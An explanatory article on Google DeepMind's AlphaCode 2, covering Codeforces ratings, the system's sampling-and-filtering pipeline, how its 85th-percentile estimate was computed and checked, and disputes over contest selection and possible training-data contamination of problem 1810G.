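# AlphaCode 2 and Gemini in December 2023 as a checkpoint for programming forecasts

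## Contest ratings, AlphaCode and what people expected from 2022 to late 2023

In competitive programming, people race to write short programs that solve set puzzles, and the website Codeforces is one of the main places they compete. On 6 December 2023 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaCode 2 and estimated that it did better than 85% of entrants in a dozen Codeforces contests. Its predecessor, AlphaCode, had placed at about the median in its own tests two years before. Forecasters cared because Codeforces ratings put people and programs on one public scale, and sites such as Metaculus and Manifold carry questions about when an AI will pass a given rating.

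### Contests and ratings

A Codeforces contest usually lasts two hours or a little more. Contestants all get the same handful of problems, ordered roughly from easy to hard, and write a program for each one they think they can solve. Afterwards the site gives each problem a difficulty rating between 800 and 3500.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the first system, uses as its example *Backspace*, a problem with a difficulty rating of 1500. The program receives two strings of letters, s and t, and must decide whether someone typing s from left to right could end up with t. In place of any letter, the typist may press Backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The strings can run to 100,000 letters and the program has two seconds, so trying every combination of key presses would take too long. The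 solution compares the strings from the end. Where the letters match, it moves one step left in both strings. Where they differ, it skips two letters of s, the one that Backspace replaces and the one before it. Most of the difficulty is in finding this method, since the code takes only about twenty lines.

The contestant submits the program to a server, which runs it on hidden tests for unusual cases and speed and reports whether it passed them all. Wrong attempts and elapsed time both carry penalties, so two people who solve the same problems can rank far apart. Div. 2 contests count only for people rated below 2100 (stronger contestants may enter unofficially), while Div. 1+2 contests count for everyone, so it is harder to beat a given share of entrants in the latter.

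Codeforces rates people much as chess federations do. If contestants A and B have ratings rA and rB, the chance that A places above B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rB − rA)/400)).

A contestant has a 50% chance of placing above someone with the same rating, a 76% chance with a lead of 200 points, and a 91% chance with a lead of 400. *Open Codeforces Rating System*, by the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov (2015), explains how to extend this from two players to thousands. A contestant's expected place is one plus the sum of each other entrant's chance of placing above them. Before one round in 2015, this formula gave an expected place of about 1.7 to the user "tourist", Gennady Korotkevich, who was then rated 3503 and whom Codeforces users often mention when they argue about machines.

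A performance rating is the rating at which a contestant's expected place equals the place they actually reached. Suppose 100 opponents all have ratings of 1500. A contestant rated 1900 would expect about nine of them to finish ahead, so anyone who comes tenth in that field has performed at about 1900, whatever their rating was beforehand. Codeforces moves a contestant's running rating only part of the way there. It takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places, finds the rating that would fit that mean, and moves the contestant halfway towards it, with a small correction against inflation. A 1500-rated contestant who came tenth in the example would gain about 112 points before that correction, although they performed about 400 points above their old rating. When a company summarises a few contests in one number, it matters which rating it reports, because the two can differ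 by hundreds of points on the same results.

The rating titles are Pupil from 1200, Specialist from 1400, Expert from 1600, Candidate Master from 1900, Master from 2100, Grandmaster from 2400 and Legendary Grandmaster from 3000, with two "International" grades in between. Each title has a colour, which contestants use as shorthand. When AlphaCode 2 came out, the user LargeCPHumanModel placed it "between blue and purple", or between Expert and Candidate Master.

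### AlphaCode's test in December 2021

DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) announced the first AlphaCode on 2 February 2022. For each problem, the system wrote a huge number of candidate programs (its sampling budget), up to a million in some tests. It threw out the roughly 99% that failed the worked examples in the problem statement and grouped the rest by how they behaved on further inputs. It then submitted at most ten programs, starting with one from the largest group, because correct programs tend to behave alike while incorrect ones can go wrong in many ways.

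Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces contests held between 1 and 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. AlphaCode's training data all predated these contests, which guards against contamination, where test problems or their solutions appear in a model's training data. The researchers submitted the chosen programs after the contests had ended and simulated the timing, assuming that 7,500 of Google's AI chips would write programs for the whole of each contest.

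Over three runs AlphaCode's average place was in the top 54.3%, so slightly more than half of the entrants did better. DeepMind's public announcement, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), described this as about the level of the median competitor. The figure depends heavily on the simulated submission times: with the smallest possible time penalties the average would have been 48.4%, and with the largest 77.2%. A Codeforces contestant could reach the median by solving the easy problems quickly. In one contest AlphaCode solved only the easiest problem, two simulated minutes in, and placed in the top 46.3%. Submitting the same program at the last moment would have put it at 95.7%. In the first run it solved 15 problems across the ten contests, never more than three in one contest, and all but one had a difficulty of 1300 or less.

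The three runs were also not fully independent, because the second and third reshuffled the programs from the first instead of generating new ones. The reported averages (60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%) therefore probably vary less than averages from fresh attempts would. Where a problem allowed several right answers, the researchers changed the outputs in the printed examples to those that most human solutions gave, which slightly favoured AlphaCode and affected about five of the problems it solved.

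Li and colleagues calculated what AlphaCode's rating would have become if it had entered the ten contests in order, and averaged the results across runs. The average was 1238, which is in the Pupil rank. By the formula above, a contestant at the Grandmaster threshold would finish ahead of an entrant with that rating about 800 times for every time they finished behind.

The same 1238 rating was higher than those of 72% of the people who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months, which is where the "top 28%" figure comes from. It differs from the top 54% figure because that one ranks AlphaCode among the entrants in each contest, and Li and colleagues suggest that stronger contestants enter more often. Suppose 100 people are active, 28 of them better than AlphaCode, and those 28 enter every contest while the other 72 enter one in three. A typical contest then has 28 stronger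 entrants and 24 weaker ones, which puts AlphaCode in the top 54%. These numbers are invented, but they show that an ordinary difference in how often people enter is enough to produce the gap. A forecast about "the 85th percentile" therefore has to specify which of the two populations it means.

### Forecasts and moods

Mirzayanov told DeepMind that the result had exceeded his expectations. He had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require contestants to invent an algorithm as well as implement it. He compared AlphaCode to "a promising new competitor".

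Codeforces users were more divided, and mostly they joked. Few comments in the thread that Una_Shem opened on the day of the announcement gave a date. In the best-supported of those that did, with 273 net votes, a user doubted that an AI would consistently solve problems "much harder than this" for at least 20 years or so. A joke with 223 votes described the leaderboard in ten years, after the AIs had all become Legendary Grandmasters. Someone else thought that no AI would surpass tourist for about ten years, and another commenter ruled out a machine beating him "in our century". The first comment is the closest to a checkable forecast, but it doesn't quantify "much harder". None of the four included a probability or a rating that an AI would reach by a stated year.

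The most interesting comment in the thread, which gives no date, came from someone who had trained to become a professional Go player and gave up after DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, appeared. The commenter pointed out that AlphaCode's programs already used binary search and bit operations correctly, and saw no strong barrier to harder standard techniques, but did not extend this claim to inventing new algorithms. The commenter compared doubts about AlphaCode to those of good Go players, who had given AlphaGo no chance against the champion Lee Sedol. The argument rests partly on this analogy, which others in the thread thought might fail because AlphaGo's successors could produce endless training data by playing against themselves, while contest programming had no obvious equivalent. One user suggested giving the model access to the tools that generate hidden tests, so that it could learn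 by trial and error instead.

A more technical doubt was how much extra sampling would help. Li and colleagues measured AlphaCode's solve rate, the share of problems for which at least one of up to ten submitted programs is accepted, at several sampling budgets. On their validation problems, the best single model solved 21.0% with a thousand samples per problem, 26.2% with ten thousand, 31.8% with a hundred thousand and 34.2% with a million. That is an average gain of 4.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that pace, solving half of the problems would take around four billion samples per problem, and the last gain was smaller than the average. Removing the limit of ten submissions improved AlphaCode's average place only to the top 48.8%, and it then needed about 29 submissions per solved problem instead of 2.4. One reader who analyzed the curve that month expected that doubling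 the model and its resources would probably improve the results by less than half, but thought that one or two innovations might steepen the curve and found that prospect frightening.

In *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called the system astonishing but thought it reasonable to expect the number of samples needed to grow exponentially with the length of the program. If a million samples bring 34% success on 20-line programs, a 200-line program, a standard assignment for a second-year student, might need 10^60. He noted that only an experiment could settle this. He also observed that AlphaCode depended completely on the worked examples in the problem statement, and estimated that without them its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, whereas human contestants would mostly cope. In March he added that every problem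 he had looked at used the same input format, so a different format might break the system.

These cautions apply more to ordinary software than to contest ratings. Contest problems always come with examples and a standard format, and many have short solutions. The exponential argument does apply to contests, but only to what happens when the same model generates more samples. Li and colleagues had found that solve rates rose faster with the number of samples for larger models, so a better model could reach a given solve rate with exponentially fewer samples. How far AlphaCode's successors would get therefore depended mainly on how fast the underlying models improved, which Davis did not predict.

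The same disagreement ran through the comments on a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*. The title is his answer to critics, whom he compared to people who meet a talking dog and complain about its grammar. Aaronson felt "pretty confident" that programming would now look different. But he guessed that the profession of programmer would last "quite far into the future", and he passed on a colleague's remark that the number of samples needed, a million, looked exponential in the number of lines of code, which would limit the size of program the method could produce. Alexander Kruel replied that AlphaCode had only 41 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and was not even fully trained, when language models with 280 billion already existed, and that larger models could need dramatically fewer samples.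 A commenter called anon85 recalled similar promises about self-driving cars by 2018 and about DeepMind's StarCraft program, and wrote, "I'll believe this scaling when I see it." The first comment under the post did give a timeframe, 10 to 15 years until AI might replace most white-collar workers, but that forecast was about the labour market, not contests.

Kruel's argument was the most useful of these to a forecaster because Kruel specified what to watch. The next public result for a general-purpose model came in March 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave GPT-4 a Codeforces rating of 392, below the 5th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was rated 260. GPT-4 also scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. On LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview problems, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems and 3 of 45 hard ones.

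GPT-4's rating of 392 and AlphaCode's 1238 are not directly comparable. OpenAI also used ten contests and ten attempts per problem, but GPT-4 could not choose its ten from a pool of a million programs and had no training aimed at contests in particular. It also solved nothing in about half of OpenAI's simulations, which pulled down its average. Its best single contest corresponded to a rating of about 1300, slightly above AlphaCode's overall rating. That result is consistent with a strong general model already being able to solve some of the same easy problems, but unreliably, a weakness that mass sampling and filtering can repair. Someone who looked only at the headline rating in the autumn of 2023 would instead have concluded that general models were hopeless at contests.

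## What Google DeepMind announced on 6 December 2023

AlphaCode 2 was a small part of Google's announcement of Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023. Gemini 1.0 was a family of general-purpose models for text, images, audio and code. The three sizes were Ultra (the largest), Pro, and Nano, which can run on a phone. Google's chatbot, Bard, switched to a version of Gemini Pro the same day, and outside developers could build on Pro from 13 December. Ultra was to follow in 2024 after more safety testing. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) gave AlphaCode 2 a few paragraphs in *Introducing Gemini* and wrote that Google had made it with "a specialized version of Gemini".

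That phrase was easy to misread because Bard and AlphaCode 2 ran different fine-tuned versions of Gemini Pro. AlphaCode 2's versions were tuned on contest problems and ran inside a pipeline that wrote up to a million programs per problem and submitted at most ten. Neither Bard nor the developer service included those versions or the pipeline. Kukołowicz told programmers who wanted to try AlphaCode 2 that they couldn't, because it was internal to DeepMind. TechCrunch pointed out that Google had never released the first AlphaCode either, and that Eli Collins, DeepMind's vice president of product, only alluded to a possible product. After Gemini 1.5 Pro came out, a developer on Google's forum was still asking, in *Relationship between AlphaCode and Gemini?*, whether it was the model behind AlphaCode 2, and supposed that tinkering with it would give the same results. Tinkering alone would not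 have matched those results, which depended on the contest tuning, the filters and up to a million attempts per problem.

AlphaCode 2's use of Pro rather than Ultra also matters for interpreting its result. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* described Pro as Google's answer to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but Pro was better at simple code. According to *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the models, Pro solved 67.7% of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4. Yet GPT-4, with nearly the same HumanEval score as Pro, had a Codeforces rating of only 392. Specialised tuning and mass sampling could evidently add a great deal to a general model of that generation, although the two companies' contest tests differed too much to say exactly how much.

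### From Gemini Pro to ten submissions

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system that follows AlphaCode's overall plan but changes almost every stage. The largest change was to start from Gemini Pro, a general model, whereas Li and colleagues had trained their own models for AlphaCode on 715 gigabytes of public code. A general model was not an obvious choice in 2022, when Li and colleagues found that a small model first trained mostly on ordinary text solved slightly fewer contest problems than one first trained on code (16.1% against 17.3%, with ten thousand samples each).

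Google DeepMind then fine-tuned Gemini Pro (continued its training on narrower data) in two rounds. The first used an updated version of CodeContests, the dataset behind AlphaCode, with about 15,000 problems and 30 million programs by human contestants. The 2022 version had 13,328 problems and, judging by its per-problem averages, about 12 million programs. The second round was shorter and used a different, "higher-quality" dataset, which Google DeepMind did not describe.

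Both rounds used a training method called GOLD, from Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*. Ordinary training raises the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or a fragment of code) in the human examples. For a problem x and a human solution with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it changes the model's parameters in the direction

Σ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

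Every token has the same weight in this sum, which pushes the model to cover all the approaches that people have taken, including those to which it gives almost no probability. In a contest, though, one correct program is enough. GOLD therefore multiplies each term by the model's current probability for that token and by a reward Q:

Σ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · Qₜ · ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

If the rewards are equal, a token with a probability of 0.9 counts 90 times as much as one with 0.01, although a minimum weight ensures that unlikely tokens still count. The model therefore concentrates on solutions that it is already partly able to produce. Pang and He class this as offline reinforcement learning because the model learns from rewards on a fixed set of human examples, not on its own attempts.

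In one test of GOLD, models wrote questions about a passage. GOLD raised the score for similarity to human questions from 14.2 to 16.1, but it also raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human text, from 29 to 158. AlphaCode had already used a variant of the method. When Li and colleagues added it to a model with a billion parameters, the solve rate rose from 10.6% to 12.4% with a thousand samples per problem, but only from 23.2% to 24.2% with a million.

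Narrowing the model's output works against AlphaCode 2's search, which depends on variety, but several of the system's other features restore it. Google DeepMind varied the training settings to produce several fine-tuned models and split the sampling budget evenly among them. AlphaCode had used two models of different sizes in its test contests. AlphaCode 2 also generated each program at a random temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. AlphaCode had used one fixed temperature.

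As in AlphaCode, each prompt included a random difficulty rating and random topic tags, such as "greedy" or "dp" (for dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller versions of it). Contestants can't see the true tags during a contest, so the system tried many to steer the model towards different methods. AlphaCode had written half of its programs in Python and half in C++, but AlphaCode 2 wrote only C++ because Google DeepMind found those programs to be better. TechCrunch's report that AlphaCode 2 also worked in Python, Java and Go seems to come from the list of languages that Pichai and Hassabis gave for Gemini.

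AlphaCode 2 then ran every program on the worked examples in the problem statement and discarded about 95% of them, including the few that did not compile. An average of 0.73% of programs from AlphaCode's largest model had passed the examples. The two systems were given different problems, so the comparison is rough, but a pass rate about seven times higher suggests that the typical program had become much better before any selection.

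About 50,000 candidates per problem remained. A separate model generated new test inputs, and the system grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on them, then kept the ten largest groups. AlphaCode had done nearly the same but had no good way to choose within a group. For AlphaCode 2, Google DeepMind fine-tuned a second Gemini Pro model to score each program from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to be correct, and the system submitted the best-scoring program from each group until one passed or all ten had failed. The choice within a group can matter because two programs that give the same outputs on the generated inputs can still differ on a hidden test, for instance if one is too slow. Li and colleagues had trained AlphaCode to predict whether programs were correct, but only as a training aid, not to choose submissions.

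Google DeepMind credited Gemini Pro with "significant increases in performance" in both writing and scoring programs. Li and colleagues had tested AlphaCode by removing one component at a time, but Google DeepMind published no such test for AlphaCode 2, so outsiders could not tell how much each component contributed. The larger dataset or the scoring model might account for more of the gain than Google DeepMind's emphasis on Gemini suggests.

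### Results and the sampling curve

AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the 77 problems in 12 recent contests, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. That is about 33 problems rather than 19, or slightly more than one extra problem per contest. Google DeepMind accurately called the improvement "1.7×" in its summary but wrote "close to 2×" further on, and Pichai and Hassabis wrote "nearly twice as many".

Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of entrants on average, which placed it between the Expert and Candidate Master ranks. Each contest had more than 8,000 participants and only six or seven problems, so thousands of people finish with the same number solved, and solving one more problem can move an entrant up many places. The launch documents gave slightly different figures for the share of entrants AlphaCode beat: 46% in the AlphaCode 2 report, 50% in *Gemini* and "nearly 50%"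 in the announcement. Platformer printed 54%, apparently from misreading "top 54%" as "better than 54%".

AlphaCode 2 did better than 99.5% of participants in its two best contests. Google DeepMind did not list the other ten results, but some must have been below the 85% average. With human help, the system scored above the 90th percentile. Programmers specified extra properties that a program had to have, and the system filtered programs by them. Google DeepMind did not say who these programmers were or what they specified. A strong contestant who knows which property to ask for may already have much of the solution, so this score is weak evidence of what the system could do alone.

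The most useful result for forecasters was probably a small graph of the solve rate against the number of samples per problem. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples to match what AlphaCode achieved with a million, which is 10,000 times fewer. Alexander Kruel had correctly argued in 2022 that larger models might need dramatically fewer samples.

The same graph also showed how little more sampling could do. Google DeepMind reported that performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of samples. Between 100 samples and a million there are four tenfold increases, over which the solve rate went from 25% to 43%. That is 18 points, or 4.5 for each tenfold increase, which gives approximately

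solve rate = 25% + 4.5 points × log₁₀(N / 100),

where N is the number of samples per problem. On this line a 50% solve rate needs about 36 million samples. A rate of 80% needs another 37 points beyond the 43%, or just over eight more tenfold increases, which comes to roughly 10¹⁴ samples for every problem.

AlphaCode's billion-parameter model, which was small even in 2022, wrote nearly five programs per second on one of Google's AI chips. At that speed, the 7,500 chips that Li and colleagues assumed for their simulated contests would need about 90 years to write 10¹⁴ programs. The number of programs needed could well be higher, since the unsolved problems are the harder ones and AlphaCode's curve bent downwards at large budgets. About 5% of the programs might pass the examples, so the system would have to pick ten submissions from trillions of candidates.

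AlphaCode gained an average of 4.4 points on its validation problems for each tenfold increase in samples, almost the same as AlphaCode 2. The problem sets differ, but it looks as if the better model mainly raised the solve rate at every sample count and hardly changed the gain from additional sampling. If AlphaCode had continued from its 25% at 4.5 points per tenfold increase, it would have needed ten billion samples to reach 43%, ten thousand times as many as it needed to reach 25%. Changing the model produced the same improvement, and any large further gain would also have to come from changing the model.

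OpenAI later provided a fairly direct comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, it built o1-ioi, a system with a selection process much like AlphaCode's. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped them by behaviour, scored them and submitted up to 50 per problem. It earned 213 points out of 600. A newer model, o3, then scored 396 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, using about 1,000 samples per problem and a very simple selection rule.

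OpenAI had trained o3 with further reinforcement learning, and the model often checked its own work by writing a slow but reliable program and comparing the outputs. Each sample involves long reasoning, so the drop in the number of samples overstates any saving in computing. Still, o3 did far better with a tenth of the samples or less and without the hand-built selection.

### Stated limits and the plan for Gemini

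Google DeepMind wrote that "a lot more remains to be done" before systems could reliably match the best human coders. It said AlphaCode 2 needed much trial and error and was "too costly to operate at scale", though it gave no price. It suspected that using Gemini Ultra as the base would improve the results, but reported no test of this.

The AlphaCode 2 Technical Report also acknowledged that the system relied heavily on being able to filter out obviously bad programs. Ernest Davis had made the same point about the original AlphaCode, and Li and colleagues' measurements of that system support it. When they picked ten programs at random, without filtering, the solve rate stayed flat however many samples they drew.

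At the end of the report, Google DeepMind said it hoped programmers would work with such systems interactively, and that it was "working towards bringing AlphaCode 2's unique capabilities to our foundation Gemini models". The general Gemini models later became much better at contest-style programming problems. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent problems of this kind, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 30.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

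Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in September 2025, in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved 10 of the 12 problems. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan could already use a lighter version of the model. In the contest, several copies of the model each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and revised their work based on all the attempts. AlphaCode 2 also made many attempts at once, but it never repaired a program that had failed. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a similar shift in another system, which learns from running its own programs and refines its answers during a contest.

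So the abilities reached Gemini, and the public, in under two years. It is less clear how much of AlphaCode 2 was carried over into Gemini. Lin and Cheng credited advances in training, reasoning and parallel attempts. They did not mention AlphaCode 2, but one of its contributors, Nate Kushman, is among the researchers whose foundational work they acknowledged.

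## How the 85th-percentile estimate was made and checked

Google DeepMind submitted AlphaCode 2's programs to Codeforces months after the 12 contests had ended, so it had to estimate where the system would have placed. It used a different method from the one it had used for AlphaCode's figure in 2022.

### From scores to a percentile

A caption in the AlphaCode 2 report explains the calculation. Google DeepMind divided each human score in a contest by the best human score in that contest, so the winner has 1 and someone with a quarter of the winner's points has 0.25. Averaging over the contests then gave a single curve that shows the typical normalised score at each percentile. If H(q) is the height of that curve at percentile q, and AlphaCode 2's own normalised scores are a₁ to a₁₂, the estimated percentile is the q for which

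H(q) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₂) / 12.

The graph marks this point at 87%, and the text gives the more cautious 85%.

For AlphaCode, the researchers had averaged the system's placings across contests. The two methods agree for a contestant who does equally well every time, but they can differ a lot for one whose results vary. Suppose that in every contest, normalised scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 sit at the 50th, 87th and 97th percentiles. A contestant who scores 0.1 in one contest and 0.5 in another has an average score of 0.3, which is at the 87th percentile on the curve, but the average of their two percentiles is 73.5.

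These numbers are invented, but the gap would be in the same direction on any curve that gets steeper towards the top, where a few strong competitors hold most of the high scores. On such a curve, a very good contest raises the average score more than a bad one lowers it. AlphaCode 2's results were uneven, as its two best contests show, but without all 12 placings nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell how much the method raised the estimate.

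The same graph puts AlphaCode at 46%. That may be the 2022 result carried over, since an average ranking in the top 54.3% means beating 45.7% of entrants. If so, the two figures on the graph come from different contests and were averaged in different ways.

Normalised scores also give hard problems extra weight, because many Codeforces contests award more points for them. One Div. 1+2 contest outside the test set listed values from 500 points for the first problem to 4,000 for the last (duality, 2023), so one hard solution can count for as much as several easy ones. Other contests have no such points. *Educational Codeforces Round 151*, which was in the test set, ranked people by problems solved and then by penalty time, with ten minutes added for each wrong attempt (awoo, 2023). Google DeepMind did not explain how it turned such results into a normalised score.

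Google DeepMind also simulated the time penalty. It assumed that AlphaCode 2 took the problems in order of difficulty and finished writing programs for the last one at the two-hour mark. With six or seven problems per contest and a million programs for each, AlphaCode 2 would have had to write nearly 900 programs per second. Google DeepMind did not say what hardware this would take.

The caption mentions no penalty for wrong attempts. In *google gemini announced*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought the progress "seems to be miscalculated" because a human contestant would lose points for wrong submissions. Google DeepMind had counted these penalties for AlphaCode, and may have done so for AlphaCode 2 without mentioning it.

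Even a perfect method would leave a wide margin with so few problems. AlphaCode 2 solved about 33 of 77, or 43%. If the problems were independent draws from a large pool, the standard error would be

√(0.43 × 0.57 / 77) ≈ 5.6 percentage points,

and the usual 95% margin about 11 points either way, so anything from 32% to 54% would be compatible with the result. Problems from the same contest often share authors and a style, which widens the margin. A correlation of 0.1 between them would raise it to about 14 points. Every contest also runs from easy to hard, so the mix of difficulties varies less than in a random draw, which narrows the margin somewhat. The improvement over AlphaCode is more secure than either system's solve rate, because both faced the same problems.

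AlphaCode's record gives an idea of how uncertain the 85th-percentile estimate is. Its average placing per contest ranged from the top 21% to the top 74% across ten contests, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. If AlphaCode 2's placings varied as much, its average over 12 contests would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

### A rating from the public submissions

On 7 December 2023, the day after the launch, Horace He, a machine-learning engineer who posts on Codeforces as Chilli, published a rating for AlphaCode 2 based on its public submissions. The accounts were easy to find because their names followed a pattern, usually an adjective and an animal, and groups of them sent dozens of programs for the same problem within a minute. A Codeforces user noticed that one of the names, AdamantChicken2, shortens to AC2, and the AlphaCode team congratulated the user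 on finding the joke.

Chilli looked for a time when the accounts had started a full run through the contests, such as about 10 p.m. on 25 October. For each problem, Chilli noted whether any account had solved it and how many wrong attempts came first. In contest 1810, for example, the system solved problems A, B, C and G, making six wrong attempts at B first. Chilli then added a time penalty following Google DeepMind's description and searched the contest's leaderboard for the rating that matched the result. In contest 1837, three solved problems and 118 penalty points corresponded to a rating of 1104.

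The average over 11 contests (Chilli skipped one) was 1630, which the opening of the post rounds up to about 1650. The run solved 43% of the problems, the same share that Google DeepMind had reported, so it was probably representative. Chilli also searched for successful AlphaCode 2 submissions to every problem this run had missed, and found them for only two.

Google DeepMind had placed the system "just between" Expert and Candidate Master. The boundary between those titles is a rating of 1900, 270 points above Chilli's estimate of 1630. By the Codeforces formula, a contestant rated 1900 finishes ahead of one rated 1630 about 83% of the time. If "just between" is read more loosely as anywhere in the Expert range of 1600 to 1899, it includes 1630, but only near the bottom.

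A rough calculation also supports a rating of 1630 over 1900. Against opponents who all have the same rating, a contestant who beats 85% of them performs about 300 points above that rating. A performance of 1900 would therefore require typical opponents rated about 1600, which is already Expert level. AlphaCode was rated 1238 and placed slightly below the median, which suggests that typical entrants in its contests were rated closer to 1270. Adding 300 points gives about 1570. The wide range of ratings in real contests raises this figure somewhat, but 1630 still fits an 85% result better than 1900 does. In the original thread on X, Horace He put a rating of about 1650 at the 85th to 90th percentile of Codeforces users. The reconstruction therefore casts much more doubt on the title that Google DeepMind attached to the percentile than on the percentile itself.

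The 1630 figure also has weaknesses. It is an average, and a few bad contests evidently pulled it down. A reader of Chilli's post suggested that the median would be fairer and gave a figure of 1778, apparently the median of the 11 contests. The 400-point improvement on AlphaCode that Chilli described compares two different measures, because 1630 is an average of performances in single contests and AlphaCode's 1238 was a running rating after ten contests. Chance also affects such averages. *When Elo Lies* (2026), a study of Codeforces ratings for later models, found differences of up to 349 points in average rating between runs on identical contests.

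Speed accounted for some of AlphaCode 2's best results. Chilli calculated its performance rating in Codeforces Round 880 as 2196, although everyone down to a rating of 1640 had solved the same problems. AlphaCode 2 placed above them because it solved easy problems quickly. Chilli considered a speed advantage legitimate for a machine, and also calculated ratings as if all the programs had been submitted at the start of the contest. But a forecaster would be wrong to read 2196 as the ability to solve Master-level problems. In the run, AlphaCode 2 solved only five problems with difficulties above 1600, rated 3200, 2200, 2100, 1800 and 1700.

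It also failed on some easy problems. Despite many attempts, none of its runs solved problem C of contest 1834, which has a difficulty of 1200. Chilli guessed that the worked examples in the problem statement revealed too little. Easy problems often have informative examples, but when they are weak, thousands of wrong programs can pass the filter, and the ten submissions may not include a correct one. Chilli expected performance to "suffer drastically" on problems with weak examples, which are common at higher difficulties.

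### The choice of contests

Google DeepMind described the contests as recent and "either from division 2 or the harder division '1+2'", but did not list them. Chilli found that 11 were Div. 2 contests and one was Div. 1+2. The headline result therefore means that AlphaCode 2 beat about 85% of entrants in contests, most of which affect only the ratings of people below 2100. Only one contest tested it against a stronger field. For later models, *When Elo Lies* found that the choice of contest division can change an estimated rating by as much as 1,122 points.

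The contests were also older than "recent" suggests. Most of the submissions dated from mid-October and November, but the latest contest was from June. Chilli wondered why Google DeepMind had not used newer contests, and why it had skipped some, such as 1844, when it used 1841 and 1845. Codeforces numbers do not always follow dates, and contest 1844 took place after the latest contest in the set. GeeksforGeeks dates it to 11 July 2023, while contest 1845 took place on 29 June. But Google DeepMind did skip at least one earlier contest. CodeTON Round 5, a Div. 1+2 contest, took place on 24 June, and it cannot have been in the set if the only Div. 1+2 contest there was from March. Google DeepMind gave no reason for leaving it out.

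Another contest in the set, number 1814, became unrated halfway through. Chilli assumed that many people then stopped trying, which would have lowered human scores and made AlphaCode 2 look better. It was one contest of 12, so the effect on the average was probably small.

Repeated testing may matter more. The accounts ran through the same 12 contests repeatedly for weeks. If the team kept the changes that improved these results, the final figure would be somewhat too high even if the models had never seen a test problem. There is no public information on how often that happened, but Chilli's search found only two problems that other runs had solved and this run had not, so repeated runs cannot have added much to the solve rate.

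### Problem 1810G

Google's launch video showed AlphaCode 2 solving problem G of contest 1810, *The Maximum Prefix*, which is rated 3200 for difficulty. One Codeforces user counted only 21 people who had solved it during the contest. *CodeTON Round 4 (Div. 1 + Div. 2, Rated, Prizes!)* (RDDCCD, 2023) had announced the contest for 31 March 2023, so solutions and an official explanation had been online for more than half a year before the launch. Several users suspected contamination of the training data.

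In the problem, a running total starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, with a separate probability for each step. The program receives a list of rewards, one for each possible highest point of the total, and must calculate the expected reward for every length of sequence. The solution uses the fact that the highest point reached from any position onwards, measured from that position, is either zero or the next step plus the same quantity for the following position, whichever is larger. This is hard to find, but the program that uses it is short and needs only a table of probabilities and two nested loops.

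Users found that AlphaCode 2's accepted programs had almost the same inner loops as the official solution, and some of the same variable names and formatting. One user checked six randomly chosen human programs accepted in the contest and found quite different loops. Another said they would have suspected two human contestants of cheating if they had submitted programs this similar. Others replied that correct solutions to such a short problem are bound to look alike. They also thought that a short, purely mathematical problem might be easier for a language model than expected from its rating, which would help explain why the system solved it but failed on a problem rated 1200.

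Rémi Leblond, who led the AlphaCode 2 team, answered Horace He on X. Leblond said the team had used a cutoff date "comfortably before the contest" for the fine-tuning data. The team had also searched the pretraining data (the much larger collection used to train Gemini Pro) for the problem, its solutions and its official explanation, and found nothing. When the team tested the model's recall, it could not recite the problem or the explanation. Before fine-tuning, Gemini Pro could not solve the problem at all.

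Leblond added that, even after fine-tuning, the share of AlphaCode 2's programs that solved 1810G was several orders of magnitude lower than on problems from its training data. The public submissions looked alike because the team had been "debugging in public" with programs from one small group, all similar to the first correct one. It was also less surprising than it seemed that the first submission was accepted, because the system had already discarded a huge number of failures and the worked example for this problem was hard to pass without a real solution.

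In the Codeforces discussion, the team wrote that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly 100% of the problems it had trained on. This is the best evidence against widespread contamination, because if it had learned the test problems in the same way, it would have solved far more than 43% of them. It does not rule out a smaller effect on one problem, such as from a similar solution in the pretraining data. Leblond could not describe that data in any detail, so nobody outside Google could repeat the checks.

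Another clue pointed towards contamination. On another occasion the accounts had submitted programs containing a function called Gamal, which came from the personal template of a contestant named Gamal74. The user who found this had seen AlphaCode 2 use the function on only one problem, the only one Gamal74 had solved in that contest. But the same version of the template appears in Gamal74's submissions from September 2022, so AlphaCode 2 could have learned it from solutions to older problems.

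The dispute affects the percentile more than the solve rate. Without 1810G, AlphaCode 2 would have solved about 32 of 76 problems, or 42%. But 1810G is hard enough to carry many points, and it came from the only Div. 1+2 contest in the set. Without it, AlphaCode 2 would have solved only the three easiest problems in that contest and placed much lower.

### Old problems and live contests

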